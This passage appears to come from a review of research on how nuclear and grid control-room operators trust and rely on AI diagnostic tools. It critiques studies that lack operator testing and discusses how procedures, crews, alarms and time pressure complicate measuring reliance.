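Some researchers deal with the shortage of operators by running no tests with them. Shin and Lee's *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* describes a neural network that diagnoses abnormal states in a nuclear plant. A second model examines which readings influenced the diagnosis and estimates whether it deserves trust. This could be very useful because operators would know which diagnoses to check. But the abstract mentions no test with operators, who might ignore or misread the estimate.

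In *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, Najar and Wang (2026) trained models to classify accidents from measurements of radioactive substances. In the abstract, they call operators' understanding of a model essential for establishing trust. They report the model's accuracy and speed, and explanations of its mistakes that agreed with engineering principles. The abstract includes no decisions or ratings by operators, so the "operator reliability" in the title appears to be a goal rather than something the study measured.

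Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, are more open about what they have and haven't tested. They designed a screen around the steps operators take to diagnose an abnormal state. It shows the most likely diagnosis, colours the plant systems that contributed most to it, and gives alternatives and confidence levels on request. A table shows whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the procedure for that diagnosis, and another panel shows how long remains before the reactor trips (shuts down automatically). The screen also flags sensors that seem faulty.

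Several of these features, particularly the sensor warning, could help operators verify a diagnosis. Cho and Lee write that the design reduces cognitive load and strengthens situation awareness, but they leave evaluation with operators to future work, in which they plan to measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. To study reliance as well, they would need to include wrong diagnoses and record which alternatives and details operators open before deciding.

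### What plant work adds to a decision

Even with enough operators and enough tool errors, accepting a recommendation can mean something different in a control room than in a laboratory. Of the five interpretations described earlier, obedience, lack of time and prior agreement are more likely in a plant.

Operators follow written procedures. On the screen designed by Cho and Lee, an operator may see that the plant meets every condition for starting a procedure and start it for that reason, whatever she thinks of the AI's diagnosis. Researchers can learn more from cases where the tool and the procedure call for different actions. In the grid pilot, though, the operating manual allowed load shedding only for the most serious violations. When ACAT recommended it for a milder problem, the manual required the operator to refuse, so a refusal would not by itself show distrust of ACAT.

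Operators also work in crews. In the NRC experiment, each student acted as one of two reactor operators, while researchers played the other operator and the supervisor from a script. Hughes and colleagues explain that real operators can reach a good outcome in many ways, which makes their decisions hard to compare, and that a scripted supervisor keeps sessions similar. But scripted colleagues will challenge a doubtful recommendation only if the challenge is in the script. In the grid pilot, the engineer played several control-room roles, so he did not have to persuade anyone else.

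In a real crew, an operator may accept a recommendation because she trusts the supervisor who has already approved it, rather than the tool. Researchers could ask each member for a private judgement before the crew discusses the case. Comparing these judgements with the crew's joint decision would then show whether discussion corrected a mistake or spread it. Studying crews reduces the sample size, because 21 operators in crews of three provide only seven independent crew decisions.

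Sharing responsibility can make checking better or worse. Suppose two operators each miss 30% of the tool's errors. If they check independently, only 9% of the errors will get past both of them. But if the second operator accepts whatever the first has approved, 30% will still get through. The log would show two acceptances in either case, so researchers have to record who checked what. An operator may also accept a recommendation she doubts because she expects a colleague to catch any mistake. Her acceptance then shows reliance on the colleague as well as on the tool.

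Alarms are another source of advice. Cho and Lee note that operators usually first recognise an abnormal situation through alarms, but their module may detect one before any alarm sounds. An operator who acts on that early diagnosis depends on the AI much more than one who acts after three alarms have pointed to the same fault. Researchers can analyse the two situations separately if they log the time of each alarm. They should also check whether the operator noticed the alarms, since operators can miss an important one when many sound at once.

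Time pressure affects refusals as well as acceptances. The grid manual gave operators 15 minutes to correct the more serious low-voltage problems. An operator with two minutes left may accept a recommendation because she can't work out an alternative, or ignore one like ACAT's because she can't translate it in time. Higher stakes don't have a consistent effect either. Yamani and colleagues cite studies in which greater risk made people rely on automation more than on human teammates, and others in which it made them use and trust automation less.

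Under some designs, doing nothing can even count as acceptance. At one of the two levels of automation that Watkins and colleagues tested, the student had to approve or override each action. At the other, the automation acted unless the student intervened within a set time. The students also had to watch 12 gauges throughout, so at the second level, a student who trusted the automation would have left the same record as one who was looking at a gauge when the time ran out.
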